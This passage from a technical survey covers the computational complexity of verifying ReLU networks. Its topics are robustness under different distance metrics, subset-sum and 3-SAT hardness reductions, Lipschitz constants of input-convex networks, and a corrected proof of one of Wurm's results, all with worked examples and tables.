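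Steinberg also proved that computing the norm is NP-hard whenever the input metric has a larger p than the output metric, with the maximum metric counted as p = ∞. Steinberg conjectured in the thesis that the only easy cases are the sum metric on inputs, the maximum metric on outputs, and Euclidean distance on both. Hendrickx and Olshevsky settled the case where both metrics have the same p. They proved that for every rational p other than 1 and 2, no algorithm approximates the norm to relative error r in time polynomial in the matrix size and 1/r, unless P = NP.

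The proof for p > 2 adds heavily weighted outputs xi + xi+1 and xi − xi+1 to the maximum-cut network. Among inputs of a given size, these outputs are largest when all |xi| are equal. The worst input is therefore close to a corner of a box, and the edge outputs determine which corner. The case 1 < p < 2 follows by transposing the matrix.

For some metrics, even rough approximation is hard. *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (2010) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the norm within any constant factor when the input p is at least as large as the output p and both exceed 2. Hendrickx and Olshevsky knew of no result for an input p smaller than the output p. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and Guruswami (2018), in *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms*, proved that approximation is hard for such pairs when both values are below 2 or both are above it, assuming that randomised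 algorithms cannot solve all NP problems in slightly more than polynomial time. *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* (2023) lists an NP-hardness result for input p = 2 and output p = 4. A stronger bound for that pair assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the 2026 refutation of that hypothesis removes the bound's support.

### When each hidden node reads one input

The sum and maximum metrics can also give different complexity when the same metric measures both input and output distances. Suppose a ReLU network has one hidden layer and each hidden node reads only one input. The difference between any two scores is a constant plus a sum f1(x1) + … + fn(xn) of functions of one variable. In a box, the coordinates vary independently, so the largest value of the sum is the sum of the largest values. Each fk is piecewise linear and reaches its maximum at a breakpoint or an end of its interval,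 so an algorithm only has to evaluate it at those points. Classification robustness and standard robustness under the maximum metric are therefore in P for these networks, even though the number of activation patterns can be exponential.

In a sum-metric ball, the coordinates share a budget: moving one of them further leaves less for the others. This is enough to encode subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the positive integers w1, …, wn add up to exactly T. For each wi, two hidden nodes compute

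gi(t) = 2·ReLU(t − wi/2) − 2·ReLU(t − wi).

This function is 0 up to t = wi/2, rises with slope 2 until it reaches wi at t = wi, and stays constant after that. For t ≥ 0, the difference t − gi(t) is the distance from t to the nearer of 0 and wi, so gi(t) ≤ t, with equality only at t = 0 and t = wi.

The network has two scores, s1 = T − 1/2 and s2 = g1(x1) + … + gn(xn). The reference point is 0, where class 1 wins, and the radius is ε = T. If some of the integers wi add up to T, let xi = wi for those and xi = 0 for the rest. This input is at distance T and has s2 = T > s1, so class 2 wins and the network is not robust.

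If no selection adds up to T, then s2 is at most T − 1 throughout the ball. To prove this, assume that no xi is negative, since negative inputs use up budget and contribute 0. Let s ≤ T be the sum of the inputs. Round each xi to the nearer of 0 and wi, and let S be the sum of the rounded values. The total rounding distance is at least |s − S|, so

s2 ≤ s − |s − S|,

and the right side is the smaller of S and 2s − S. Since S is the sum of a selection, it is an integer other than T. If S ≤ T − 1, the bound S suffices. If S ≥ T + 1, then 2s − S is at most 2T − (T + 1) = T − 1.

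For the integers 3, 5 and 6, some inputs give the following values:

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Sum distance from 0 | g1, g2, g3 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 0) | 8 | 3, 5, 0 | 8 |
| (3, 4, 0) | 7 | 3, 3, 0 | 6 |
| (0, 0, 7) | 7 | 0, 0, 6 | 6 |

For the target T = 8, the first score is 7.5, and s2 exceeds it at (3, 5, 0). For T = 7, the first score is 6.5. The possible sums are 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14, so no selection gives 7, s2 never exceeds 6, and the network is robust. Under the maximum metric, no search is needed. With radius 4, for example, all three inputs can be 4 at once, and the largest s2 is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.

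Classification robustness under the sum metric is thus co-NP-complete even for these simple networks. However, a standard algorithm solves subset sum in about n·T steps by keeping a table of the reachable sums up to T, so the hard instances need biases with many digits. By contrast, the constants in the 3-SAT networks are small, apart from a few that grow with the size of the formula.

Wurm's 2024 paper left open whether Lipschitz robustness of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete under the sum metric. It is, and the proof again uses the gap between T − 1 and T. The network now has the single output ReLU(s2 − (T − 1)) instead of the two scores. If no selection adds up to T, this output is 0 throughout the ball. Otherwise, it is 0 at the reference point and 1 at some input at distance T. Lipschitz robustness with ε = T and L = 1/(2T) therefore holds exactly when no selection adds up to T. The problem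 is also in co-NP, so it is co-NP-complete.

### Decision stumps

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, found the same difference between metrics for another classifier, an ensemble of decision stumps. A decision stump compares one input coordinate with a threshold and outputs one of two numbers. The ensemble adds the outputs of many stumps, so it is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer of step nodes that each take one input.

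Under the maximum metric, the exact method in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) groups the stumps by coordinate and finds the worst value of each coordinate separately. For every ℓp distance with finite p > 0, Wang and colleagues prove that the search for a misclassified input is NP-complete by reducing from knapsack, which asks whether some selection of items has total weight at most C and total value at least D. Each item i becomes a stump on its own coordinate, and the sum of the |xk − x̄k|^p may be at most C. Crossing the stump's threshold adds the item's weight wi to this sum and lowers the ensemble's score by the item's value.

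The proof needs small repairs. It places the thresholds at distances wi^(1/p), which are usually irrational, but rational approximations suffice because the weights are integers. A coordinate exactly at its threshold must also count as having crossed it, and D must become D − 1/2 so that a selection worth exactly D makes the score negative.

The following classification combines Wang and colleagues' results with earlier ones they cite. In the column for p = 0, distance is the number of changed coordinates.

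| Classifier | Maximum metric | p = 0 | Finite p > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| Ensemble of stumps | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A single tree is easy to verify for every p because each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs, and moving each coordinate as little as possible to reach its interval gives the nearest point of the box. For stumps and p = 0, an algorithm computes how much each coordinate can lower the score, sorts these amounts and takes the largest ones. For other finite p, Wang and colleagues round the budget to multiples of a small step and fill in a table, much as in the subset-sum algorithm. The rounding ensures that the method never accepts a non-robust ensemble, though it can fail to accept a robust one.

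### Euclidean balls around the input

For Euclidean classification robustness, the certificates need only a small change. Fix an activation pattern of a ReLU network and a class i other than the expected class j. The inputs with this pattern on which the score of i is at least that of j form a polytope. Finding its nearest point to x̄ means minimising

(x1 − x̄1)² + … + (xn − x̄n)²

subject to linear inequalities, which is a convex quadratic program.

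The nearest point x* is rational. Some of the inequalities hold with equality at x*, and x* is the foot of the perpendicular from x̄ to the solution set of those equations, so linear equations with rational coefficients determine it. By Cramer's rule, x* has polynomially many digits. The certificate for a "no" answer consists of the pattern, the class i and x*. Checking it involves comparing the squared distance with ε², and both are rational even when the distance is not.

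Ties need separate treatment if a violation requires class i to score strictly higher than class j. If x* is closer than ε, a violation exists whenever i scores strictly higher somewhere in the polytope, because moving slightly from x* towards that input gives a violation inside the ball. A linear program can test whether such an input exists. If x* is at distance exactly ε, it is the only candidate, so we only need to compare its scores for i and j.

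In the small example network, the condition for class 2 in the upper wedge is x1 + x2 ≥ 3/2. The nearest point to (0, 0) is (3/4, 3/4), at squared distance 9/8 = 1.125. In the right-hand wedge, the condition is x1 + 3x2 ≥ 3. The nearest point satisfying this inequality alone is (0.3, 0.9), at squared distance 0.9, but it violates the wedge's condition x1 ≥ x2, so the nearest point in the wedge is again (3/4, 3/4). The class changes just beyond Euclidean distance √1.125 ≈ 1.061, compared with 0.75 in the maximum metric and 1.5 in the sum metric. The network is robust for ε = 1.06, since 1.06² = 1.1236 is below 1.125, but not for ε = 1.07, since 1.07² = 1.1449 is above it.

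Euclidean classification robustness is thus in co-NP, and a lemma in Wurm's 2024 paper implies that it is also co-NP-hard. For networks that may use ReLU, the lemma reduces classification and standard robustness under the sum or maximum metric to the same problem under any p-metric with p ≥ 1. For the sum metric with x̄ = 0, the p-ball of radius ε contains the sum ball of the same radius, so the reduction adds layers in front of the network that map the p-ball onto the sum ball and leave every point of the sum ball unchanged.

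These layers treat the coordinates in order and keep track of the remaining budget. If b is what the earlier coordinates have left of ε, the layers replace xi with

ReLU(xi) − ReLU(xi − b) − ReLU(−xi) + ReLU(−xi − b),

which clamps xi to the interval from −b to b. For ε = 1, the point (0.8, 0.6) lies in the Euclidean ball but not in the sum ball. The first coordinate stays at 0.8 and leaves a budget of 0.2, so the result is (0.8, 0.2). (Wurm's printed formula subtracts the last term instead of adding it, which would push negative inputs outwards.) On the Euclidean ball, the extended network then has exactly the outputs that the original has on the sum ball.

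For the maximum metric, the layers clamp each coordinate to the interval from −ε to ε. The resulting box does not fit in the p-ball of radius ε, so the new instance needs a larger radius, such as nε. For standard robustness, additional nodes combine all the output changes into one number, because the size of a single number is its absolute value under every p-metric.

The lemma shows that the other p-metrics are at least as hard as the two linear ones. Proving the claim about ∃ℝ would need a different reduction, from systems of polynomial equations to robustness problems, which the paper does not contain.

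### Other values of p

For integers p ≥ 3, the nearest point is usually irrational, even when the network is a single affine map. If c > 0, the p-distance from the origin to the half-space a1x1 + … + anxn ≥ c is c divided by the q-norm of a, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p = 3, q is 3/2, so the ball of radius ε reaches the half-space exactly when

|a1|^(3/2) + … + |an|^(3/2) ≥ (c/ε)^(3/2).

Suppose the identity network has scores 2x1 + 3x2 and 4. For ε = 1, the first score can reach the second if 2√2 + 3√3 is at least 8. The sum is about 8.025, so the critical radius is about 0.998. A few digits are enough for this comparison because it has only two square roots, but nobody knows how many digits an exact comparison may need when there are many, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for comparing sums of square roots.

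This obstacle concerns only near-ties. For a fixed pattern, convex optimisation can compute the critical radius to any number of digits in polynomial time. The obstacle is also much weaker than ∃ℝ-hardness, because the square roots appear only in one sum and the network cannot multiply them together.

### Distances greater than δ

A violation of standard robustness requires the output distance to be greater than δ. Suppose that the input metric is linear and the output metric has an integer p. For a fixed activation pattern, the inputs in the ball form a polytope, and each output change ti is an affine function of the input. The function

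|t1|^p + … + |tm|^p

is convex, so along any line segment its largest value is at one of the ends. Its maximum over the polytope is therefore at a vertex. Vertices have polynomially many digits, and both the value at a vertex and δ^p are rational. The pattern and a vertex thus form a certificate, and the problem is in co-NP. Finding the right vertex can be hard, as the maximum-cut networks show, but the certificate supplies it.

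In the example network with ε = 1, the score changes from (0, 0) are h2 and 2·h1. With the sum metric on inputs, the part of the ball in the right-hand wedge has vertices (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0) and (1/2, −1/2). At these vertices, the squared changes sum to 0, 4, 5 and 1, respectively, and the vertices in the other wedges give at most 4. The largest Euclidean output change is therefore √5. The network is robust for δ = 2.3, since 2.3² = 5.29 is more than 5, but not for δ = 2.2, since 2.2² = 4.84 is less than 5.

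Wurm (2026) uses the vertex argument to study how precisely a network's output reveals its input. In the inversion resistance problem, we are given a network, an input specification A, an output specification B and a number δ, and must decide whether every two inputs in A with outputs in B are within distance δ of each other. A "yes" for small δ is bad for privacy, because anyone who observes an output in B then knows the input almost exactly.

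A certificate for "no" contains the activation patterns of two copies of the network and a vertex of the resulting polyhedron of input pairs. If the distance is unbounded on this polyhedron, the certificate contains a direction in which the distance grows without limit instead of a vertex. Wurm concludes that inversion resistance of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete for every fixed positive integer p, including p = 2 (Euclidean distance). The value of p must be fixed or written in unary because δ^p could otherwise have exponentially many digits.

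Wurm proves hardness by a reduction from reachability, adding an input t between 0 and 1 that the network ignores. If some input reaches B, then setting t to 0 and to 1 gives two inputs that reach B at distance 1, so the condition fails. If no input reaches B, the condition holds because there are no inputs to compare. Wurm notes that nobody would ask the privacy question about an unreachable output, and leaves open whether the problem stays hard when B is reachable.

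It does, by a small change to the 3-SAT construction. Let g be the network that is 0 everywhere if a formula is unsatisfiable and 1 at every satisfying assignment. Let the inputs z1, …, zn range from 0 to 1/(2n), let t range from 0 to 1, and require the output

ReLU(t − g(2n·z))

to be 0. The input with t = 0 and all zi = 0 always qualifies. If the formula is unsatisfiable, t has to be 0, so any two qualifying inputs are within 1/2 of each other in every p-metric. If it is satisfiable, t can take every value from 0 to 1 at a satisfying assignment, and two qualifying inputs are at least 1 apart.

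Under the sum metric, inversion resistance is co-NP-hard even for identity networks, which have no ReLU nodes. This follows from Rohn's proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether every solution of a system of linear inequalities has absolute values that sum to at most L. The systems in the proof are symmetric, so −x is a solution whenever x is, and the largest distance between two solutions is twice the largest sum for one solution. Under the maximum metric, inversion resistance is in P for identity networks, because one linear program per coordinate finds the largest difference in that coordinate.

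Wurm also explains why a curved metric does not lead to ∃ℝ here. Squaring networks lead to ∃ℝ because their products can be combined into any system of polynomial equations. In inversion resistance, all constraints but one are linear, and that one is convex, so they cannot be combined in this way. If p is rational but not an integer, sums of radicals appear again. For example, when p = 3/2, the value at a rational vertex is a sum of square roots, and Wurm leaves open whether the problem is still in co-NP.

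### Euclidean distance on both sides

Standard robustness with Euclidean distance on both inputs and outputs is in P for identity networks, because it only requires the eigenvalue test. For ReLU networks it is co-NP-hard, but neither argument for membership in co-NP applies. The nearest-point argument works only if the violated condition is linear, and here it is not. The vertex argument works only if the region has finitely many corners, but here the region for one activation pattern is the intersection of a polytope and a Euclidean ball.

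The worst input can lie on the curved part of that region, at an irrational point. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, −4), the worst input is about (0.526, −0.851), where the second coordinate divided by the first is minus the golden ratio. Wurm's 2026 theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that every constraint except the distance bound is linear.

Membership in co-NP still seems likely, because each activation pattern gives only two quadratic conditions, however large the network is. In 2005, Dima Grigoriev and Dmitrii Pasechnik published an algorithm that finds sample solutions for any fixed number of quadratic conditions in polynomial time. A proof would also have to handle the pattern's many linear inequalities, perhaps by having the certificate list those that hold with equality. Euclidean Lipschitz robustness raises the same difficulty, because a violation requires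 the squared output change to exceed L² times the squared input change, and the difference of these two squares is generally not convex.

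## 2018 to 2026: Lipschitz constants and convex networks

The Lipschitz constant of a network f with one output is the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·d(x, y) for all inputs x and y.

Lipschitz robustness requires this bound only when one of the two inputs is the reference point x̄ and the other lies within distance ε of it. In 2024, Wurm also defined a global version, which covers all pairs of inputs at most ε apart, and noted that the value of ε does not affect this version. If two inputs are further apart, we can divide the line segment between them into steps of length at most ε, and the bounds for the steps add up to the bound for the whole segment.

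Computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard under every p-metric, even with one hidden layer. If the network is convex, the problem can be solved in polynomial time under the sum metric but is still NP-hard under the maximum metric.

A known Lipschitz constant guarantees some robustness at every input. If one score leads another by μ at x̄, and the difference between the two scores has Lipschitz constant L, then the first score stays ahead at every input closer to x̄ than μ/L. Wurm pointed out in 2026 that individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for similar people, is also a Lipschitz condition.

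### Duality: from distances to gradients

A ReLU network with one output is affine on each of finitely many regions, so its gradient a = (a1, …, an) is constant within each region. A step t inside the region changes the output by a1·t1 + … + an·tn. Under the sum metric, a step of size 1 has the greatest effect if it changes only the coordinate with the largest |ai|. Under the maximum metric, every coordinate can change by 1 at once, so the greatest effect is |a1| + … + |an|.

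A longer step may cross several regions, but this cannot produce a steeper rise. The borders divide the step into parts, and on each part the output changes by at most the region's greatest effect times the length of the part. The Lipschitz constant is therefore

- the largest absolute gradient coordinate in any region, under the sum metric;
- the largest sum of absolute gradient coordinates in any region, under the maximum metric.

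The sum metric on inputs leads to a maximum over the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the maximum metric leads to their sum, which is an example of duality. For any other p-metric with p > 1, the Lipschitz constant is the largest q-norm of a gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With several outputs, a matrix replaces the gradient and a matrix norm replaces the q-norm.

The hidden nodes of the small example network are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The table gives the gradients of two functions built from them.

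| Wedge | Active nodes | Gradient of f = 2·h1 + h2 | Gradient of u = 2·h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand | h1, h2 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Upper | h1 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Lower | h2 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Left-hand | none | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both functions have Lipschitz constant 3 under the sum metric and 4 under the maximum metric.

The function u determines the network's class, because s1 − s2 = 3 − u. Class 1 leads by 3 at (0, 0), so the class cannot change within distance 3/3 = 1 in the sum metric or 3/4 in the maximum metric. The true distances are 3/2 and 3/4, so only the second bound is exact. The constant 3 in the sum metric comes from the x2 coordinate of the gradient in the right-hand wedge, but no straight path from (0, 0) runs in the x2 direction inside that wedge. Lipschitz robustness at (0, 0) holds with the smaller constant L = 2, which gives the exact distance 3/2.

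Duality also places deciding whether the Lipschitz constant is at most L in co-NP for both linear metrics. If the constant exceeds L, some activation pattern has a gradient that is too large, and that pattern serves as a certificate. An algorithm can compute the gradient from the pattern, but it must also check that the pattern's region contains a small ball. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The pattern with both nodes active is possible only at x = 0, where both weighted sums are 0, but its formula is 2x, which has slope 2. A linear program can exclude such patterns by making every inequality strict, except those that hold for all inputs.

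### From Euclidean distance to every p

In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2026), Froese, Grillo and colleagues trace the hardness results back to 2018, when Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis proved that even a rough estimate of the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute in the sum and maximum metrics for networks with two hidden layers. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about N^(1−c) of the true value, where N is the length of the instance and c > 0 is any constant.

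Approximating the Lipschitz constant to within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. The proof can use the 3-SAT network g from the proof that equivalence is co-NP-hard. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is 0 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If the formula is satisfiable, g takes the values 0 and 1, so the constant is positive. An approximation algorithm would have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

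The same argument works with fewer layers than this network has. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output. Applying one more ReLU node to that output produces a network with two hidden layers, whose Lipschitz constant is 0 exactly when the original output is never positive. Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is therefore NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers and every p.

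The argument cannot work with one hidden layer, because an algorithm can test in polynomial time whether such a network is constant. Each hidden node bends the function along one hyperplane. The algorithm groups the nodes that share a hyperplane and checks whether the bends in each group cancel. If they do, it checks whether the remaining affine function is constant.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues prove this for every p by a reduction from multicoloured clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, every two of which are joined by an edge. The network has one input per colour and represents each vertex by an integer. These integers form a Sidon set, meaning that no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum of the integers for an edge's two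 endpoints identifies that edge.

Two kinds of functions are used to test whether a choice of vertices forms a clique. For each colour c, a function of xc is 0 except near the numbers of that colour's vertices, and at each of these numbers it rises to 1 with slope 8 and falls again. For each pair of colours r and l, a function of xr + xl has a similar spike with slope 4 for each edge between those colours, located at the sum of the numbers of the edge's two endpoints. If all T = k + k(k − 1)/2 functions are positive at the same input, the chosen vertices form a clique.

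To turn this count into a Lipschitz constant, Froese and colleagues add an input y and replace every xc with xc + T·y, so that changing y moves all the spikes together. A vertex spike has slope 8T in the direction of y, and so does an edge spike, because both of its inputs move. If there is a clique, all T functions rise together just below the corresponding input, and the slope in the direction of y is 8T². If there is no clique, then for any given input, at least one function is 0 everywhere near it. Each of the others adds a gradient of size at most 8(T + 1), so the Lipschitz constant is at most 8(T + 1)(T − 1) = 8T² − 8.

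For a triangle with one vertex of each colour, the vertex numbers can be 1, 2 and 4, and the edge sums are 3, 5 and 6. There are six functions, so T = 6, and the slope just below the input (1, 2, 4) is 8·36 = 288. If one of the edges is missing, at most five functions can be positive together, and the Lipschitz constant is at most 8·7·5 = 280. These bounds hold for every p ≥ 1 because they use only the triangle inequality and the fact that changing a single coordinate by 1 is a step of size 1 under every p-metric.

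### Convex networks and the corners of the ball

A ReLU network is input-convex if all its weights after the first hidden layer are non-negative. Its biases and the weights on its inputs may be negative. Such a network computes a convex function, because ReLU nodes and sums with non-negative weights preserve convexity. The function f = 2·h1 + h2 is input-convex, but u = 2·h1 − h2 is not, because its weight on h2 is negative.

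For an input-convex network f, let f0 be the same network with all biases set to 0. Far from the origin, the biases are negligible next to the inputs, so f0(t) is the slope that f eventually reaches in direction t. The slope of a convex function never decreases along a line, so f is never steeper in direction t than f0(t). The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest value of f0(t) over all t of size at most 1.

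Since f0 is also convex, it reaches this largest value at a corner of the unit ball. The sum-metric ball has 2n corners, the signed unit vectors, and the maximum-metric ball has 2^n, the sign vectors. For f = 2·h1 + h2, which has no biases, they give the following values:

| Signed unit vector | f | Sign vector | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | (1, 1) | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | (1, −1) | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, 1) | 0 |
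| (0, −1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | 0 |

The largest values, 3 and 4, equal the Lipschitz constants computed from the gradients. Computing the constant for the sum metric therefore takes 2n runs of the network, whatever its depth. The maximum metric takes 2^n runs, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues prove the same two results by solving 2n or 2^n linear programs over a polytope that describes the gradients. Their proof and the argument with corners also cover maxout nodes, which output the larger of two linear expressions.

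Convexity is necessary here. At the signed unit vectors, u takes the values 1, 2, 0 and −1, but its Lipschitz constant under the sum metric is 3. Removing the biases can also erase all information about a function. For example, ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, but without biases it is 0 everywhere.

The restriction matters for classifiers, since both scores of the example network are input-convex but their difference is not. Adding the constants of the two scores still gives an upper bound on the constant of the difference. Under the sum metric, s1 = 3 + h2 has constant 1 and s2 = 2·h1 has constant 2, so the bound is 3, which is the exact constant of the difference. Under the maximum metric, the constants are 2 and 4, so the bound is 6, while the exact constant is 4. The bound of 6 guarantees robustness only up to distance 1/2, instead of the 3/4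 given by the exact constant.

Checking the corners also decides Lipschitz robustness at a reference point x̄. Along any ray from x̄, the average slope of a convex function never decreases with distance, so it is largest at the edge of the ball. Only rises need checking, because if f falls by some amount between x̄ and x, convexity forces it to rise by at least as much on the opposite side of x̄. An input-convex network is therefore Lipschitz robust exactly when f exceeds f(x̄) by at most L·ε at every corner of the ball of radius ε. For the sum metric, this check takes 2n + 1 runs of the network.

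Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm computes the Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network under the maximum metric. The maximum-cut network has one output xu − xv for each edge of a graph, and summing the absolute values of these outputs gives an input-convex network with two ReLU nodes per edge. Its Lipschitz constant under the maximum metric is again twice the size of the maximum cut, while under the sum metric it is only the largest number of edges that meet at a vertex.

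### Zonotopes and the other metrics

In an input-convex network with one hidden layer, we can move the output weights into the hidden nodes and write

f0(x) = ReLU(w1·x) + … + ReLU(wk·x).

The gradient in a region is the sum of the vectors wi that belong to active nodes. All these gradients lie in a zonotope, the set of sums t1·w1 + … + tk·wk with every ti between 0 and 1, and the corners of this zonotope are gradients of f0. Computing the Lipschitz constant under a p-metric therefore means finding the point of the zonotope with the largest q-norm.

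For f = 2·h1 + h2, the vectors are (2, 2) and (1, −1), and the zonotope is the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (1, −1). Its largest coordinate is 3, its largest sum of absolute coordinates is 4, and its longest vector, (3, 1), has Euclidean length √10 ≈ 3.16. Clustering and signal processing use the same problem, called "longest vector sum", which means choosing vectors from a list so that their sum is as long as possible. In 2007, Baburin and Pyatkin solved it in polynomial time when length is measured by the largest coordinate, and found a fixed-parameter algorithm for the sum of absolute coordinates. The result for convex networks extends both cases to any depth.

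For p strictly between 1 and ∞, every point on the surface of the unit ball is an extreme point, so there is no finite list of directions to try. Whether a fixed-parameter algorithm could still exist remained open until 2026. According to Froese and colleagues, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana then proved that the Euclidean case is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, which makes such an algorithm very unlikely. Cao and colleagues and Das and colleagues independently proved the same for every fixed rational p in this range.

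| Network with one output | Sum metric | Maximum metric | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | P | P | P |
| Input-convex, any depth | P | NP-hard, fixed-parameter tractable in n | NP-hard, W[1]-hard in n |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| ReLU, two or more hidden layers | NP-hard to approximate within any factor | NP-hard to approximate within any factor | NP-hard to approximate within any factor |

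The W[1]-hardness applies to computing the constant exactly. An algorithm can approximate the constant L of a convex network by evaluating f0 on a finite grid of directions. If every unit vector has a grid point within distance η, the largest value on the grid is at least (1 − η)·L, because f0 changes by at most L·η over that distance. The number of grid points depends only on n and η, so this is a fixed-parameter algorithm for every metric. For one hidden layer, random sampling can also reduce the number of hidden nodes to about n·log n/η² with a small change in the constant. An algorithm can then try all corners of the smaller zonotope. Cao and colleagues gave a deterministic approximation algorithm.

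### An error in the proof for Lipschitz robustness

Wurm's 2024 corollary lists Lipschitz robustness under the maximum metric among the co-NP-complete problems for ReLU networks. The statement is true, but the hardness proof in the March 2024 preprint contains an error. The proof uses the network M, which counts the satisfied clauses of a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, and sets x̄ = (1/2, …, 1/2), ε = 1/2 and L = 2m − 1.

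If the formula is satisfiable, M rises from 0 at x̄ to m at a satisfying assignment, which is at distance 1/2. Lipschitz robustness allows a rise of only m − 1/2 at that distance, so the network is not robust. If the formula is unsatisfiable, M is at most m − 1, which is within the bound at distance 1/2. The bound is lower at smaller distances, so the proof must also show that M does not rise too quickly near x̄. The preprint argues that M grows linearly from x̄ to the surface of the cube because no ReLU node changes pieces in between, but the nodes that limit each clause's value to 1 can change pieces there.

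The unsatisfiable formula with all eight clauses on p, q and r shows the effect. It has m = 8, so L = 15. When all three inputs have the same value, the network gives these results:

| Value of every input | Distance from x̄ | M | Allowed by L = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 |

At 0.6, each unnegated literal is 0.2 and each negated literal is 0. The eight clauses contain twelve unnegated literals, so M is 12·0.2 = 2.4. The network therefore violates Lipschitz robustness even though the formula is unsatisfiable, so the reduction gives the wrong answer. The preprint's proof for the global version uses the same network and L, so it fails on this example too.

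### A repair for both linear metrics

The following construction avoids the problem. Let g be a ReLU network with one output that is never negative, and suppose that g(x̄) = 0. Define

F(x) = g(x) + ‖x − x̄‖,

where ‖x − x̄‖ is the distance from x to x̄ in the chosen metric. Then F(x̄) = 0, and Lipschitz robustness with L = 1 requires

g(x) + ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ ‖x − x̄‖

for every x in the ball. This holds exactly when g is 0 on the whole ball.

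ReLU nodes can compute the distance in both linear metrics. For the sum metric, they add up ReLU(xi − x̄i) + ReLU(x̄i − xi) over all coordinates. For the maximum metric, the network can have n outputs, |xi − x̄i| + g(x) for each i. The maximum metric on outputs then selects the largest, which is g(x) plus the maximum distance.

Now let g be the 3-SAT network ReLU(M(x) − (m − 1)), with x̄ = (1/2, …, 1/2). The ball around x̄ of radius ε = 1/2 in the maximum metric, or n/2 in the sum metric, contains all truth assignments. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is 0 everywhere and F is robust. If it is satisfiable, g is 1 at a satisfying assignment and F is not robust. For the eight clauses, the input (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) no longer causes a violation, because M is 2.4 and g is 0, so F equals the distance from x̄, which is within the bound. For the satisfiable formula (p or q or r) and (not p or not q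 or r), the input (1, 0, 0) gives g = 1. Under the maximum metric, F then changes by 1.5 while the input moves by 0.5.

Lipschitz robustness is therefore co-NP-hard under both metrics, and the certificates described earlier show that it is in co-NP, so it is co-NP-complete under both, even with L fixed at 1. The subset-sum network had already settled Wurm's open question about the sum metric, but it required long numbers, which the 3-SAT network does not. Wurm also asked whether the sum and maximum versions reduce to each other in general. For ReLU networks they do, because both are co-NP-complete.

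The construction also reduces classification robustness directly to Lipschitz robustness. An algorithm first runs the network at x̄ to check that the expected class has the highest score there. It then sets g to the sum of the amounts by which other scores exceed the expected class's score. Without the added distance, a bound with L = 1 might not detect a g that is positive but very small.

For the 3-SAT network, g alone is enough if L is small. Every truth assignment lies within distance n/2 of x̄ under any p-metric with p ≥ 1, so with ε = n/2 and L = 1/n, Lipschitz robustness allows the output to change by at most 1/2. A satisfying assignment changes it by 1. Lipschitz robustness is therefore co-NP-hard under Euclidean distance as well, but this does not settle whether it is in co-NP. The same g also repairs the proof for the global version under the maximum metric, because its Lipschitz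 constant is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2 if it is satisfiable.

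## 2021 to 2026: fixing the input dimension, depth or width

In 2021, Sälzer and Lange asked whether reachability becomes tractable when the input dimension is fixed. This matters for controllers, which often read only a few sensors. Reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete even with a single input, so fixing the input dimension is not enough on its own. If the number of layers is fixed too, an algorithm can list all the regions on which the network is affine and check them in polynomial time. The degree of the polynomial grows with the input dimension and the number of layers, and the hardness results make it unlikely that any algorithm can avoid this growth.

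### Counting linear regions

Each ReLU node in the first hidden layer switches between its two pieces on a hyperplane, which is a line if the network has two inputs. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from n. For fixed d, this sum grows like n^d, while the number of activation patterns is 2^n.

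Suppose three nodes have the weighted sums x1, x2 and x1 + x2 − 1. The lines where these sums equal zero form a triangle and divide the plane into 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. The eighth activation pattern would require x1 and x2 to be negative and their sum to exceed 1, so no input produces it.

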